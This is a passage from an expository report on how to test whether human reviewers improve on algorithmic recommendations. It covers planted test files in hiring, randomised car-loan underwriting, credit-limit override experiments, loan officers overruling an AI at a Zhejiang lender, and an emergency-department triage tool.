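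The main objection to invented files is that people may behave differently when nothing is at stake. In hiring, organisers can reduce this problem by mixing the files into the ordinary queue, so that recruiters cannot tell which applicants are real. They should tell recruiters beforehand that the queue will include some test files. They also have to remove the invented applicants before anyone draws up the final shortlist, and make sure that none of them has displaced a real person. Mixing in invented cases is harder in triage, where a nurse can see who is in the waiting room, so a hospital would need to use simulated cases in a separate exercise.

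Each test file with a wrong recommendation must contain evidence that a competent reviewer could use to recognise the error. For example, the AI might rank an applicant low for lacking a licence that her CV clearly lists. The test should include applicants ranked too high and applicants ranked too low. It should also include correctly ranked applicants, because otherwise a recruiter who overrides every recommendation would get a perfect score. To test for discrimination, organisers need sets of similar files that differ in the applicants' race or sex, because one file will rarely reveal the pattern.

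The share of wrong recommendations in a test also affects the result. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study checked more when they expected the AI to be wrong more often. If organisers plant wrong recommendations in a quarter of the test files but the real system is wrong only 5% of the time, recruiters will probably be more alert in the test than in ordinary work. Organisers should keep planted errors about as rare as real ones, which means running the test for longer to collect enough of them.

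A handful of errors gives a very imprecise estimate of how often reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 12 of 20, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%, though it will be wider if a few reviewers handle most of the files. Organisers should therefore spread the errors across reviewers and decide before the real trial begins what catch rate they require.

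## Car loans assigned at random to a machine or a human underwriter

A US car lender randomly assigned real borrowers' loan applications to either a machine or a human underwriter to decide whether to lend and on what terms. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025) found that the machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the humans' loans and had a 6.8% lower default rate.

### How the lender divided the applications

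The lender buys loans from car dealers. A customer agrees on a price with a dealer, who sends the credit application to several lenders at once. Interested lenders bid for the loan, and the dealer takes the most profitable bid that the customer will accept. Most of these customers had poor credit. They paid about 19% interest on average, and almost one loan in four ended in default.

From the end of 2012, the lender sent each application at random, with equal probability, to a new automated system or a human underwriter. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues put the total at about 2 million applications from 4,000 dealerships. The automated system was a regression equation that estimated default risk from facts such as income and credit score. Human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted applicants into risk tiers, each with its own interest rate.

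Both the machine and the human underwriters could accept or refuse an application, and they set the interest rate and the discount, which is how far below face value the lender buys the loan from the dealer. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), adds that dealers sometimes gave human underwriters extra information that helped a borrower get credit. Neither borrowers nor dealers knew about the experiment, so they couldn't avoid one kind of underwriter, but they also couldn't refuse to take part, as applicants in an EU test could.

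The machine did everything a human underwriter normally does, and Jansen and colleagues describe no point at which an employee could override it. The experiment therefore compared full automation with ordinary human underwriting. No arm combined the two, so the experiment doesn't show how much letting employees override the machine would have helped.

### Which loans the comparison covers

About 140,000 of the 2 million applications (7%) became loans, and the comparison of profits and defaults covers only those. In the other cases, the underwriter refused the application or the lender did not win the loan.

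Applications were assigned at random, but the machine and the human underwriters then decided which loans to make and how to price them, so the two groups of borrowers differed. For example, people who borrowed through a human underwriter had higher average credit scores but were also more likely to have been bankrupt. The results therefore show how the lender's loan book would change if it switched to the machine, but not whether the same person would be less likely to default on a loan from the machine.

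The two arms produced roughly equal numbers of loans, but they may have refused different numbers of people. The machine might have accepted more applicants and then lost more auctions because it charged higher rates. In discussion slides that share the study's title, *Rise of the Machines*, Indarte (2021) noted that data on refused applicants would also help to check whether the assignment was random.

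### The lender's profit and the default rate

The researchers calculated profit as a share of what the lender paid for each loan:

Profit ratio = (present value of payments and recoveries − cost of the loan) / cost of the loan

Recoveries are what the lender gets back after a default, mainly by selling the car. The average profit ratio was 26.4% for the humans' loans and 2.7 percentage points higher for the machine's, a relative improvement of 10.2%.

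When the data ended in July 2019, the full original term had passed for only 13% of the loans. For loans that borrowers were still repaying, the researchers estimated future payments with a model trained on the lender's earlier loans. These estimates do not seem to explain the result, because the gap was 2.5 points among loans whose full term had passed.

The default rate was 23.5% for loans underwritten by humans and 1.6 percentage points lower for those underwritten by the machine, with a margin of error of roughly 0.8 points either way.

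The 2020 draft found no difference in defaults between the arms in the first 18 months of a loan. The default rate on loans assigned to the machine was 6.9% lower by 24 months and 8.3% lower by 36 months. To detect this difference, organisers of a one-year test, the longest that the EU's rules allow outside a sandbox, would have to keep following the loans after the test ended. A lender that expanded its use of a machine after a year of good results would not yet know the effect on defaults.

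### Where the gap was widest

The machine's profit advantage over human underwriters was largest among the riskiest borrowers. In the online appendix, Jansen and colleagues divide borrowers into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income. The profit gap was 5.3 points for people with the lowest scores and highest debts, and smallest, at 1.8 points, for those with middling scores and the lowest debts. According to the published abstract, the machine and human underwriters performed similarly on low-risk, less complex loans, but the appendix shows a gap of 2.6 points for people with the highest scores and lowest debts.

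One explanation is that people struggle to weigh many risk factors at once, though lenders often assume that human underwriters are most useful on complicated applications. In this experiment, any benefit from the extra information dealers passed on was too small to make up for the humans' weaker pricing of risky loans.

The gap between the machine and the underwriters was also unusually wide just below one of the lender's limits. Underwriters had to seek an exception and charge a higher rate when a high-risk customer wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, and many of their loans were just under that limit. In that range, the machine's profit lead grew to 7.5 points, and its advantage in defaults after 36 months was 8 points larger than on loans with slightly different loan-to-value ratios.

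The underwriters' pay probably contributed to this. According to Indarte, they earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay based on how their loans performed. An underwriter could win more contracts by offering a risky customer a low rate just below the limit. Some of the machine's lead probably came from pay and pricing rules that the lender could have changed without replacing the underwriters. An extra arm, in which humans used the machine's risk estimates or worked for a fixed salary, would have shown how much of the lead came from these rules.

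### What the borrowers gained and lost

Interest rates averaged 0.44 percentage points higher on loans underwritten by the machine than on those underwritten by humans. On an average loan of $17,800 over 69 months, that adds a little over $4 a month, or about $300 over the full term. The gap in rates was 0.29 points after the researchers adjusted for differences between the borrowers, cars and loans.

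Higher interest raises the lender's profit at the borrower's expense, so a trial that measures success by profit can favour a machine simply because it charges more. The lower default rate is a better sign for borrowers, because a lender can repossess a defaulter's car, sue for the remaining debt and sometimes collect it from their wages. But the machine may have lent to people who were less likely to default in the first place and left some of the others without a loan, so the lower rate does not prove that it spared anyone these problems.

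A trial concerned with applicants would need different outcomes:

| Outcome | What the lender's data covered | What applicants would need |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | Nothing on the people refused | Whether they borrowed elsewhere and repaid |
| Price | The interest rate on its own loans | The rate each applicant finally paid, at any lender |
| Later hardship | Defaults and money recovered | Repossessions, wage deductions and missed payments on rent or other debts |

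Because applicants were assigned at random, researchers with credit reports for all 2 million could have compared everyone sent to the machine with everyone sent to a human, whether or not this lender gave them a loan. That comparison would have shown whether more people in the machine arm ended up without a car or with an expensive loan from a rival. It would also have avoided the problem that the two arms had different borrowers.

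Such a comparison matters especially in this market because applicants can try another lender after a refusal or a high bid. Between three and ten other lenders usually competed for each loan, so an applicant whose price the machine set too high could sometimes borrow more cheaply elsewhere. The 0.44-point difference applies to the loans the lender made, and the average effect on all applicants could be smaller. That effect could grow if rival lenders adopted similar machines and their prices converged, a possibility that Indarte raises.

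The researchers also checked for racial differences, but only by area. They found little relationship between the share of Black, Asian or Hispanic workers near a dealership and the chance that the machine had underwritten a loan there. This is weak evidence about individual applicants, and it doesn't cover those who were refused.

### When the pandemic changed the conditions

All these results come from the years before COVID-19. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined what happened to automated underwriting when the pandemic disrupted jobs and incomes. The data come from public reports on car loans that lenders had bundled and sold to investors. These reports state whether each loan had automated or human underwriting.

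Lenders normally have an automated system approve or refuse the clearest cases and send the rest to a human analyst. Without random assignment, comparing the two groups would mix up the quality of the decisions with the difficulty of the cases.

Khoei looked for credit scores at which a lender's use of automation jumped. Volkswagen's finance company had such thresholds at 660 and 700, and Nissan's had one at 720. Someone who scores 698 is about as risky as someone who scores 702, but the second person is more likely to get an automated decision. If defaults also jump at the threshold, the method of underwriting is a plausible cause. Khoei compared about 180,000 loans within 20 points of these thresholds and examined how the difference changed after the pandemic began.

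In the September 2025 version of the study, automated and human-underwritten loans defaulted at similar rates before the pandemic. Afterwards, the default rate over 36 months was an estimated 14.3 percentage points higher for automated loans. The margin of error runs from about 2.5 to 26 points, and only 2.7% of all loans in the sample defaulted within that time. The estimate is therefore some evidence that automated underwriting got worse, but it doesn't reliably show by how much.

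The estimate is so imprecise because crossing a credit-score threshold raised the chance of automated underwriting by only about 8.5 percentage points before the pandemic. For most borrowers, scoring a few points higher or lower did not change whether a machine or a person decided. The method attributes the whole change in defaults at the threshold to the small group for whom this did change, which magnifies both real and chance differences more than tenfold.

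The two versions of *When Models Fail* differ on whether the machine lost an earlier advantage over human underwriters. The July 2025 draft covered 13,924 loans and reported fewer defaults on automated loans before the pandemic. Their performance then worsened by 6.3 points relative to human underwriting, leaving them 1.8 points behind. The later version covers far more loans and finds no earlier advantage, although it could easily have missed one as small as the 1.6 points found in the randomised experiment.

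The explanation changed too. The July draft found no significant change in loan terms, but the September version found that, after the pandemic began, human underwriters made smaller loans relative to the value of the car than the machines did. Khoei argues that the underwriters recognised that government support had inflated credit scores, and that they expected layoffs in the worst-hit industries. This is plausible, but the data do not record the underwriters' reasons. Automated loans also became more expensive, which could itself have caused some of the defaults.

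Random assignment would give stronger evidence because it would cover borrowers at every credit score, whereas the thresholds provide evidence only about people with scores near 660, 700 and 720. It would also rule out the possibility that a lender changed something else at the same score. Khoei found no sudden differences in borrowers' incomes or, before the pandemic, in loan terms, but such checks can't cover everything a lender might do. Like the randomised experiment, the study lacks data on refused applicants. If analysts became stricter during the pandemic, part of their success may have consisted of refusing people who would have repaid.

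A second comparison covers almost 4.5 million loans. After the pandemic began, 36-month defaults at fully automated lenders rose by 2.6 points relative to lenders that used both methods, and interest rates rose by 0.4 points. In a 2026 conference poster, Khoei interprets the higher rates as lenders passing part of the risk of a failing model on to customers. The increase in defaults was concentrated among borrowers with low incomes or low credit scores, the kind the machine had done best with in the randomised experiment.

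This comparison is more precise, but the two groups of lenders were already very different before the pandemic, when 2.2% of loans at fully automated lenders defaulted within 36 months, compared with 8.3% at the others. Khoei adjusts for income, credit score, state and type of car, but lenders with such different customers could have fared differently in the pandemic for other reasons.

### Whether keeping human underwriters is worth the cost

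A trial run in stable times can underestimate the value of people's ability to intervene, because it includes their ordinary mistakes but few cases where the machine errs because its past data no longer apply. The same limit applies to a hiring tool tested while jobs are plentiful, or a triage model tested before an epidemic. A larger sample does not solve this problem if all the cases come from the same stable period.

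The counterargument is that ordinary months are far more common, and human underwriters are less accurate in all of them. The two car-loan studies together give a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose humans cause 1.6 more defaults per 100 loans in normal times, as in the randomised experiment. If a crisis worsens the machine's performance relative to humans by 14.3 points, the two would have equal default rates overall when about 11% of loans are made in crisis conditions (1.6 ÷ 14.3). If it worsens by only 2.6 points, that share rises to about 62%, which would make a strong case for the machine. Both figures are only illustrations, since the experiment covered much riskier borrowers than most of those in Khoei's data.

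A lender can reduce the cost by using the machine in normal times and keeping enough trained underwriters on staff to take over some decisions in a crisis. In Khoei's data, lenders that used both methods moved only 2.6% of their loans from machines to people after the pandemic began, which Khoei attributes to a shortage of trained staff. Fully automated lenders had no underwriters to shift loans to. The gap in defaults narrowed over the following years, so the machines seem to have recovered as newer data became available. If so, human underwriters would be most valuable in the first months of a crisis, when there is no time to train new ones.

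A lender could keep underwriters in practice by continuing to send them a random tenth of applications after the trial. If the difference found in the experiment held, this would add about 1.6 defaults per 1,000 loans across the whole business. It would also maintain a fair comparison between humans and the machine as conditions change. But defaults would reveal a problem too slowly, since the arms in the experiment did not differ for the first 18 months. So a stopping rule for a credit model also needs earlier warning signs, such as a jump in unemployment or in missed first payments.

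## Credit trials that varied the power to override and the reasons shown

In the car-loan experiment that Jansen and colleagues analysed, no employee could override the machine. Other researchers have let people make the credit decision and varied how easily those people could depart from the machine's advice, or how much of its reasoning they saw.

### A slider for changing the recommended credit line

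In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) studied 428 suppliers that let business customers pay for goods after delivery. Such a supplier is in effect a lender, and the credit line is the most a customer may owe it. These debts carry no interest, so the supplier's main decision is the size of the line.

The average supplier had more than 7,000 customers, too many to investigate closely. All 428 subscribed to Credit2B, a platform that pools suppliers' payment records with other data. Its neural network predicts whether a customer will pay on time and produces a score from 0 to 100. The platform recommends a credit line by starting with the amount that would suit a customer with a perfect score, given how much the two companies trade, and reducing it for lower scores.

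Before the experiment, credit staff could not always depart from this recommendation. Most suppliers used the platform's credit report in the paperwork for approving a loan. Some made staff follow it strictly, while others allowed small changes or asked a senior manager to approve larger ones.

On 30 November 2018, half of the suppliers got a slider with a marker at the recommended credit line. Staff could drag the marker towards "conservative" for a smaller line or "aggressive" for a larger one, and were told to do so if they had private information about the customer. Dragging it also changed the figure in the credit report, so staff could depart from the machine's advice and still have the right paperwork. The other suppliers, the control group, kept the old screen, which showed a single fixed figure. Many of them could still depart from that figure with more effort or a manager's consent.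 The experiment varied how hard it was to override the machine, and had no group in which the machine acted alone.

To form the groups, the researchers drew a random number between 0 and 1 for each parent company and gave the slider to those that drew 0.5 or less. None of the suppliers knew that they were in an experiment. Costello and colleagues then compared how the two arms changed over time:

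Effect of the slider = (slider arm after − slider arm before) − (control arm after − control arm before)

Subtracting each arm's earlier level removes any lasting differences between the suppliers that remained by chance after random assignment. The control arm's change is then subtracted to remove anything that affected all suppliers, such as Christmas orders.

The platform did not record how staff used the slider, so the researchers inferred it from the gap between what each customer owed and the credit line the machine had recommended. This gap averaged 62% of the recommended line. After the launch, it increased by 18% more in the slider arm than in the control arm.

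The suppliers' total lending did not detectably change. Staff made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, which shifted credit toward customers with low scores. They seem to have used the slider largely to help customers they thought the machine undervalued.

### Which customers the staff judged better than the machine

Over the next two months, late payment fell by 13% more in the slider arm than in the control arm. This is the study's measure of "default", but it counts any payment that became up to 30 days late, which is much milder than never paying. The risk of a debt going to a collection agency also fell more in the slider arm.

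The improvement came mainly from private companies without a Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn account. For listed companies, and for private companies on social media, the two arms did about equally well. This is probably because the machine had little data on the least visible companies, while the staff who dealt with them knew more. Before the experiment, one supplier complained in a survey that the scores were excellent for well-established companies but fell short for certain others.

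Staff were also more likely to have commented on customers whose credit they later moved far from the recommendation. One comment in the platform's files records a customer's assurance that it would eventually pay, because the supplier had given it 45 days from the start. A supplier who has dealt with the customer may be able to judge whether to trust such a promise, which would be weak evidence from a stranger.

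The slider worsened payment and credit scores where suppliers competed for the same customers. Among customers with an above-average number of suppliers, late payment rose in the slider arm relative to the control arm. Their credit scores from Experian, a separate credit agency, fell by 1.2 points more than in the control arm, on a 100-point scale.

Staff may have accepted this risk to win business. Total orders rose 68% more in the slider arm, although the order data don't show which customers placed them. That figure is doubtful, because total credit hardly changed and the order data come largely from customers' own projections. The possibility still matters when organisers judge an override, because a risk manager would count a generous credit line for a risky customer as a mistake, while a sales manager might count it as a good decision.

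Two months is a short time for judging credit decisions. The researchers did not register in advance which customer groups they would compare, so some differences between groups could be due to chance, although they followed earlier theories about where private knowledge matters. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

The borrowers were firms, which can often buy from another supplier when one cuts their credit, whereas a person refused a car loan may have no alternative. The experiment also predates current AI systems, and staff might have less to add to a system that could read their comments and correspondence.

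### Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons

The slider let staff act on what they knew but did not help them decide when to do so. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, tested whether seeing an algorithm's reasons helps loan evaluators decide when to override its recommendation. In the four arms of their field experiment, evaluators saw either limited or rich information about applicants, with or without the reasons behind the recommendation. Evaluators in every arm could override the recommendation.

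In all four arms, evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than evaluators or the algorithm alone. Tian Lu, one of the researchers, explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. Such rare mistakes are easy to miss. Dell'Acqua found that recruiters checked less when they had a better AI.

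When evaluators saw the reasons, more of their overrides were in cases the algorithm had got wrong, though they did not disagree with it much more often. Too much disagreement made decisions worse.

Lu also reports that the collaboration reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing wrongful acceptances. This is the result that matters most to applicants, but in the interview Lu gave only the direction of these changes, not their size. He also did not explain how the researchers handled the missing outcomes of refused applicants.

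Contradictions within the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators to choose well. In an invented example, an algorithm recommends refusing a shopkeeper a loan and lists the three facts that weighed most: six years of punctual repayments, rising sales and a recent change of address. The first two would normally support a loan. An evaluator who sees only the word "refuse" has no reason to pick out this file. If she also sees the list, she can tell that the reasons fit the recommendation badly and ask the shopkeeper why he moved. When every listed fact supports refusal, she can accept the recommendation and spend her time on other files.

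Other kinds of disagreement were less useful. Wang and colleagues found that evaluators disagreed more when they made decisions differently from the algorithm, but this difference did not in itself improve the results. For example, an evaluator who gives more weight to income than the algorithm does will override it often, without noticing anything wrong with a particular recommendation.

The experiment varied whether evaluators saw the reasons, but not whether a file contained contradictions, so files with contradictory reasons may have been unusual in other ways that made human judgement more valuable. The finding is still a good argument against tidying up an explanation before a reviewer sees it. If a lender used software to turn the three facts about the shopkeeper into a smooth paragraph in favour of refusal, the evaluator would lose the warning that the contradiction gave her.

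### Why reasons may need information to go with them

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage experiment with a large microloan company in Asia. They varied how much information evaluators received, whether evaluators worked with the machine, and whether they saw its explanations. Evaluators who had both a large volume of information and the machine's explanations significantly reduced the default rate compared with the machine alone. With only one of the two, they did not improve on the machine's results.

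Lu and Zhang attribute this to active rethinking. The combination led evaluators to connect new facts about an applicant with ones they had overlooked, and some of these connections exposed the machine's mistakes. For the shopkeeper, an explanation that mentions a change of address would be of little use on its own, but if the file also included a lease for larger premises, the evaluator could see that the business was growing. Without the explanation, she might never have looked for the lease among hundreds of other entries. The rethinking also narrowed gender gaps and made predictions more accurate.

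The accuracy result is important because evaluators could also have reduced defaults simply by refusing more people.

The two experiments varied the same two things, but their results match only in part. Wang and colleagues found that people improved on the algorithm even with limited information and no reasons, whereas Lu and Zhang found an improvement only when people had plenty of both. The difference might come from the algorithms, the evaluators or how each team measured success. An organiser should therefore test whether reviewers add anything with the screen they will use, and should not assume that adding an explanation will always help.

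Part of the difficulty is that people often give an algorithm the same weight in every case. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (2025) summarises three experiments in which Balakrishnan and colleagues asked people to predict demand with an algorithm's help. Participants tended to settle on an average of the two predictions:

Final figure = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × algorithm's figure

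The weight w stayed about the same whether or not the person knew something the algorithm didn't. Suppose a credit manager would give a customer a credit line of $80,000 and the algorithm recommends $40,000. If w is 0.5, she settles on $60,000, a compromise that a slider makes very easy. That amount is too low if she knows that the customer has just signed a large contract, and too high if she has only a vague good feeling about the company.

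Participants did better when they knew which inputs the algorithm used. Listing the inputs is simpler than explaining each recommendation, because the list is the same for every case. A credit manager who knows that the algorithm has no data on new contracts can tell that her own information about them is worth acting on.

### What made overrides profitable at a Chinese lender

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined a company in Zhejiang province that lends to small-business owners. Until 2020, loan officers made its lending decisions. From 2021 to mid-2023, an AI system made them without human intervention. The company then brought loan officers back, partly because a 24% cap on interest rates stopped the AI from offsetting high risks with higher rates. It also wanted to reach more kinds of small business, for which the available data were presumably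 less informative.

Currently, the AI uses more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company randomly assigns the application to a loan officer, who talks online with the applicant for about 30 minutes. A customer officer, the employee who helped the applicant apply, joins the call. The loan officer then makes the final decision and has to write down the reasons.

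The officers' decisions differed a lot from the AI's recommendations. Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024, and the AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of them. On average, the officers approved larger credit lines than the AI recommended (about 162,000 yuan against 127,000), at lower interest rates (14.5% against 18.2%) and for longer terms (25 months against 17).

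The researchers estimated that the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms and would have earned 12,109 yuan on the AI's. The officers therefore raised estimated profit by about 9% on average, but their credit lines were 27% larger than the AI's. They lowered estimated profit on about 43% of loans.

Nobody observed what would have happened on the AI's terms, so these estimates rest on assumptions. For applicants whom the AI would have refused, Chen and colleagues assumed that the company would have lent the money to somebody else at the previous month's average rate, and that the same share would have been repaid. The estimate therefore can't show whether the AI was right to refuse them. Overriding a refusal was associated with higher added profit, but not after the researchers controlled for the size, rate and length of the loan.

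The study is more informative about which overrides did better. The researchers used the officers' notes and the company's records to sort the loans by circumstance, then measured how much more or less profit the officers added in each. The table converts their results into percentage points of the amount borrowed. For comparison, the officers added 0.21 points on the average loan.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in profit added by the officer |
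|---|---|---|
| Notes discuss support from the borrower's family | 13% | +0.46 |
| Notes explain a lawsuit or odd cash flow | 15% | +0.44 |
| Notes are unusually long | 25% | +0.37 |
| An existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +0.22 |
| Notes discuss the prospects of the business | 14% | +0.22 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1.00 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual for that time of day | 41% | −0.70 |
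| Customer officer works in a remote area | 13% | −0.60 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38% | −1.47 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −0.48 |
| Approval just before or after a holiday | 5% | −0.38 |
| Approval at the busiest hours | 26% | −0.23 |

The top five rows concern soft information, meaning facts that are hard to turn into data. For example, an officer might learn in the meeting that a borrower's debts rose because she renovated her home and that the work is now finished. A conspicuous entry in the file can prompt the officer to ask about it. *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) found that loan officers used striking facts as red flags to decide where to look for soft information. The contradictory reasons in the experiment by Wang and colleagues may have worked similarly.

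The next three rows concern incentives. Officers may be lenient with people from their home province. They also seldom travel to remote areas to check on the customer officers there, who may present an applicant too favourably. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind had a reason to approve marginal loans. The result for shared home provinces is the easiest to act on, because the company already assigns applications at random and could exclude officers from the borrower's province.

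Chen and colleagues take it as a sign of algorithm aversion when officers lent to people with other debts or asked for documents that the AI had already processed. Officers were confident, and one told the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model", but these are indirect measures of aversion. An officer who asks for a bank statement may distrust the AI for no good reason, or may be checking whether it had the right data. At the Allegheny hotline, access to the original records helped workers catch wrong scores, so a lender would be unwise to forbid such checks. The result for document requests was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers considered all the circumstances together.

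The last two rows suggest fatigue, though the differences are fairly small. A lender could spread applications more evenly over the day, which would cost less than most other safeguards.

All of these differences are in the lender's profit. The company rarely lost the money it lent, so the researchers could not test whether officers' decisions affected such losses. Its debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives, friends and business partners to shame the borrower into paying, and China does not allow personal bankruptcy. A loan that a family repaid under this pressure can count as a success in the profit figures.

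### A change in how the lender paid its officers

In the first half of 2024, the company had no formal rule for judging loan officers, and they had reason to approve as many loans as they could. On 1 July it began judging them equally on the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months.

Afterwards, information about family support and business prospects added more to profit, and shared origins and remote areas reduced it less. But falling behind colleagues reduced profit more than before, as did the circumstances that Chen and colleagues associate with algorithm aversion and fatigue. Officers who knew that a default would cost them money seem to have worked harder on each case, but also to have trusted their own judgement more when the AI's was better.

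The study compared two half-years and had no control group. At about the same time, the company separated its loan department from the department that recruits borrowers, and the officers had gained six months' experience with the AI. A lender could get firmer evidence by first introducing a new pay rule for a random half of its officers, although with only 24 officers such a trial would detect only large effects.

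### Judging overrides by their results

A lender's override rate does not show whether its officers correct mistakes, just as the rate did not for the recruiter who overrode 30 recommendations at random. In the invented cases below, four lenders each receive 1,000 applications, and every recommendation is either right or wrong.

| Lender | AI's wrong recommendations | Overrides | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Wrong decisions in the end |
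|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 90 | 210 | 220 |
| B | 400 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 160 |
| C | 100 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 76 |
| D | 100 | 30 | 3 | 27 | 124 |

Officers at lenders A and B override the AI at the same high rate. A's officers more than double the number of wrong decisions, while B's officers, who work with a much worse AI, prevent most of the harm it would cause. Officers at C and D override only 3% of recommendations, but their overrides improve the decisions at C and worsen them at D.

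Even the rate can be misleading if the lender keeps incomplete records. Chinese privacy rules barred the company in Zhejiang from keeping data on applicants it had refused, so the figure of 60.9% covers approved loans only. According to the company, officers rarely refused anyone the AI had approved. For every 100 approved loans, officers overturned about 61 of the AI's refusals, but the number they upheld is unknown. If they upheld 20, they overturned 75% of the AI's refusals, and if they upheld 200, they overturned only 23%.

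When both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help if more than half of them are right. In lending the errors usually differ in cost. If a repaid loan earns the lender g and a default costs it L, overturning a refusal pays off for the lender only when the chance of repayment is above

L / (L + g)

If a lender gains $1,000 on each loan that is repaid and loses $4,000 on each that is not, it breaks even when 80% of borrowers repay. Suppose officers overturn 100 refusals and 70 of the borrowers repay. The officers were right in most cases, but the lender loses $50,000. Seventy applicants got a loan they could afford, which the AI would have denied them, and 30 ended up with a debt they could not pay. Organisers need to decide how to weigh these outcomes before the trial starts, or they will be tempted to choose the weights that suit the results.

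These trials also need outcomes for overrides in both directions, including those where an officer refuses an applicant the AI would have approved. The lender can get those outcomes by granting the loan anyway to a small random share of these applicants. The risk is modest if the AI is reasonably accurate, since it recommended lending to them, and some people get a loan that an officer had mistakenly refused. Cases where the officer and the AI both favour refusal are harder to test this way, because those loans are more likely to fail and leave the borrower in debt.

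An experiment like the one with the slider gives some reviewers more power to override the machine and compares all outcomes in the two arms. This shows whether the extra power does more good than harm overall, without anyone having to classify each override. Written reasons for each override help to explain why, but the platform in the slider experiment did not save what staff had done or ask them for a reason.

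When overrides are rare, organisers need a long trial to judge them. Lender C's officers were right in 27 of 30 overrides, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 74% to 97%. If officers must be right 80% of the time to keep the power to overturn refusals, 30 cases are too few to show whether they meet that threshold.

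## Hospital trials in which a nurse or physician could overrule the AI

The loan officers in Zhejiang talked to an applicant for about half an hour before they accepted or overruled the AI's advice, but an emergency nurse has only a few minutes to decide how long a patient can safely wait. Two US hospital studies let clinicians intervene at different points. In one, nurses saw an AI's advice before setting each patient's priority. In the other, an AI questioned patients directly while a physician watched, ready to stop the conversation.

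### Five levels of urgency

Triage means sorting patients by urgency as they arrive. US emergency departments most often use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels.

| Level | When the nurse chooses it | What usually follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient needs life-saving treatment now | Treatment at once |
| 2 | The patient is at high risk of getting worse | A bed within minutes |
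| 3 | The patient is stable but probably needs several kinds of test or treatment | Often a long wait |
| 4 | The patient probably needs one kind of test or treatment | A separate fast track |
| 5 | The patient needs only an examination or a prescription | A separate fast track |

Nurses put 50 to 70% of patients at triage level 3, according to ACEP Now's *Data Driven Approach Yields New Approach for Emergency Department Triage* (2023). The article cites a study of 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals, in which one patient in three got the wrong level. Nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to only 66% of the patients who needed life-stabilising treatment. Errors were especially common among Black patients, people from poorer neighbourhoods and people with complicated medical histories. A triage tool can therefore make many mistakes and still improve on nurses' triage.

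### From a patient's data to a recommended level

The article's authors, Hinson and Levin, helped to develop such a tool, now a commercial product called TriageGO. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, describe how it works. It uses the patient's age, sex, way of arriving, main complaint, current medical problems and vital signs (heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood pressure and oxygen level). From these it estimates the probability of three outcomes:

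- critical care, meaning that the patient dies in hospital or enters intensive care
- emergency surgery, within 12 hours of the decision on where the patient goes next
- admission to hospital

The tool recommends level 1 or 2 if a patient's probability of critical care or emergency surgery is above a set threshold. For all other patients, it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on their probability of admission.

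The tool therefore assigns the lower levels differently from the usual rule, which counts the tests and treatments a patient will need. A patient who needs blood tests and a scan but will almost certainly go home could be level 3 under the usual rule and level 4 under the tool's.

The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a short explanation in plain language. The explanation comes from a method called Shapley Additive Explanations, which divides a prediction among the facts behind it:

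Estimated risk = average risk + contribution of each fact about the patient

In an invented example, the average patient has a 3% risk of needing critical care. A man's low oxygen level adds 5 percentage points, his fast pulse adds 3 and his youth subtracts 1, so his risk is 10%. The nurse reads that his oxygen level and pulse raised his priority.

The tool has no data on how the patient looks, so its output doesn't show that he is grey and sweating. The clinician can see this herself and can choose any triage level. Her override doesn't delay the patient, since she makes it before he joins a queue.

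### What changed after the launch

Levin and colleagues calculated what the tool was worth to three emergency departments in one health system. They relied on a 2025 clinical study by Taylor and colleagues in the journal *NEJM AI*. The study covered 174,648 visits, from 180 days before each department started using the tool to 180 days after. The departments started at different times between May 2021 and April 2023.

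| Level the nurse assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

The median stay in the department fell from 311 minutes before the launch to 292 after. Taylor and colleagues attributed about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences between the periods. The gains were larger for the sickest patients, who reached critical care more than two hours sooner, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news report on the study.

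Nurses also gave a high priority to a larger share of the patients who later died in hospital or entered intensive care. The share of all patients at levels 1 and 2 fell, so this improvement did not come from rating more patients as urgent. If the patients were similar in both periods, the nurses were sorting them better.

The main danger is to the 12,366 extra patients at levels 4 and 5. Chest pain became more common among low-priority patients after the launch. Most chest pain is harmless, but it can be the main sign of a heart attack. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the emergency department, so their results would not include a patient who went home from the fast track and collapsed two days later.

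Missing outcomes are a smaller problem in triage than in hiring or lending, because an emergency department eventually examines nearly everyone, including patients the nurse ranked too low. But the triage level can affect the outcome. A patient with an infection who gets antibiotics quickly because of a level 2 rating may never need intensive care, and the correct rating will then look like a false alarm in the records.

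### What agreement with the advice shows

The nurses recorded the level they chose and whether they agreed with each recommendation. Taylor and colleagues found that nurses who often agreed with the tool generally did better than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed always did worse.

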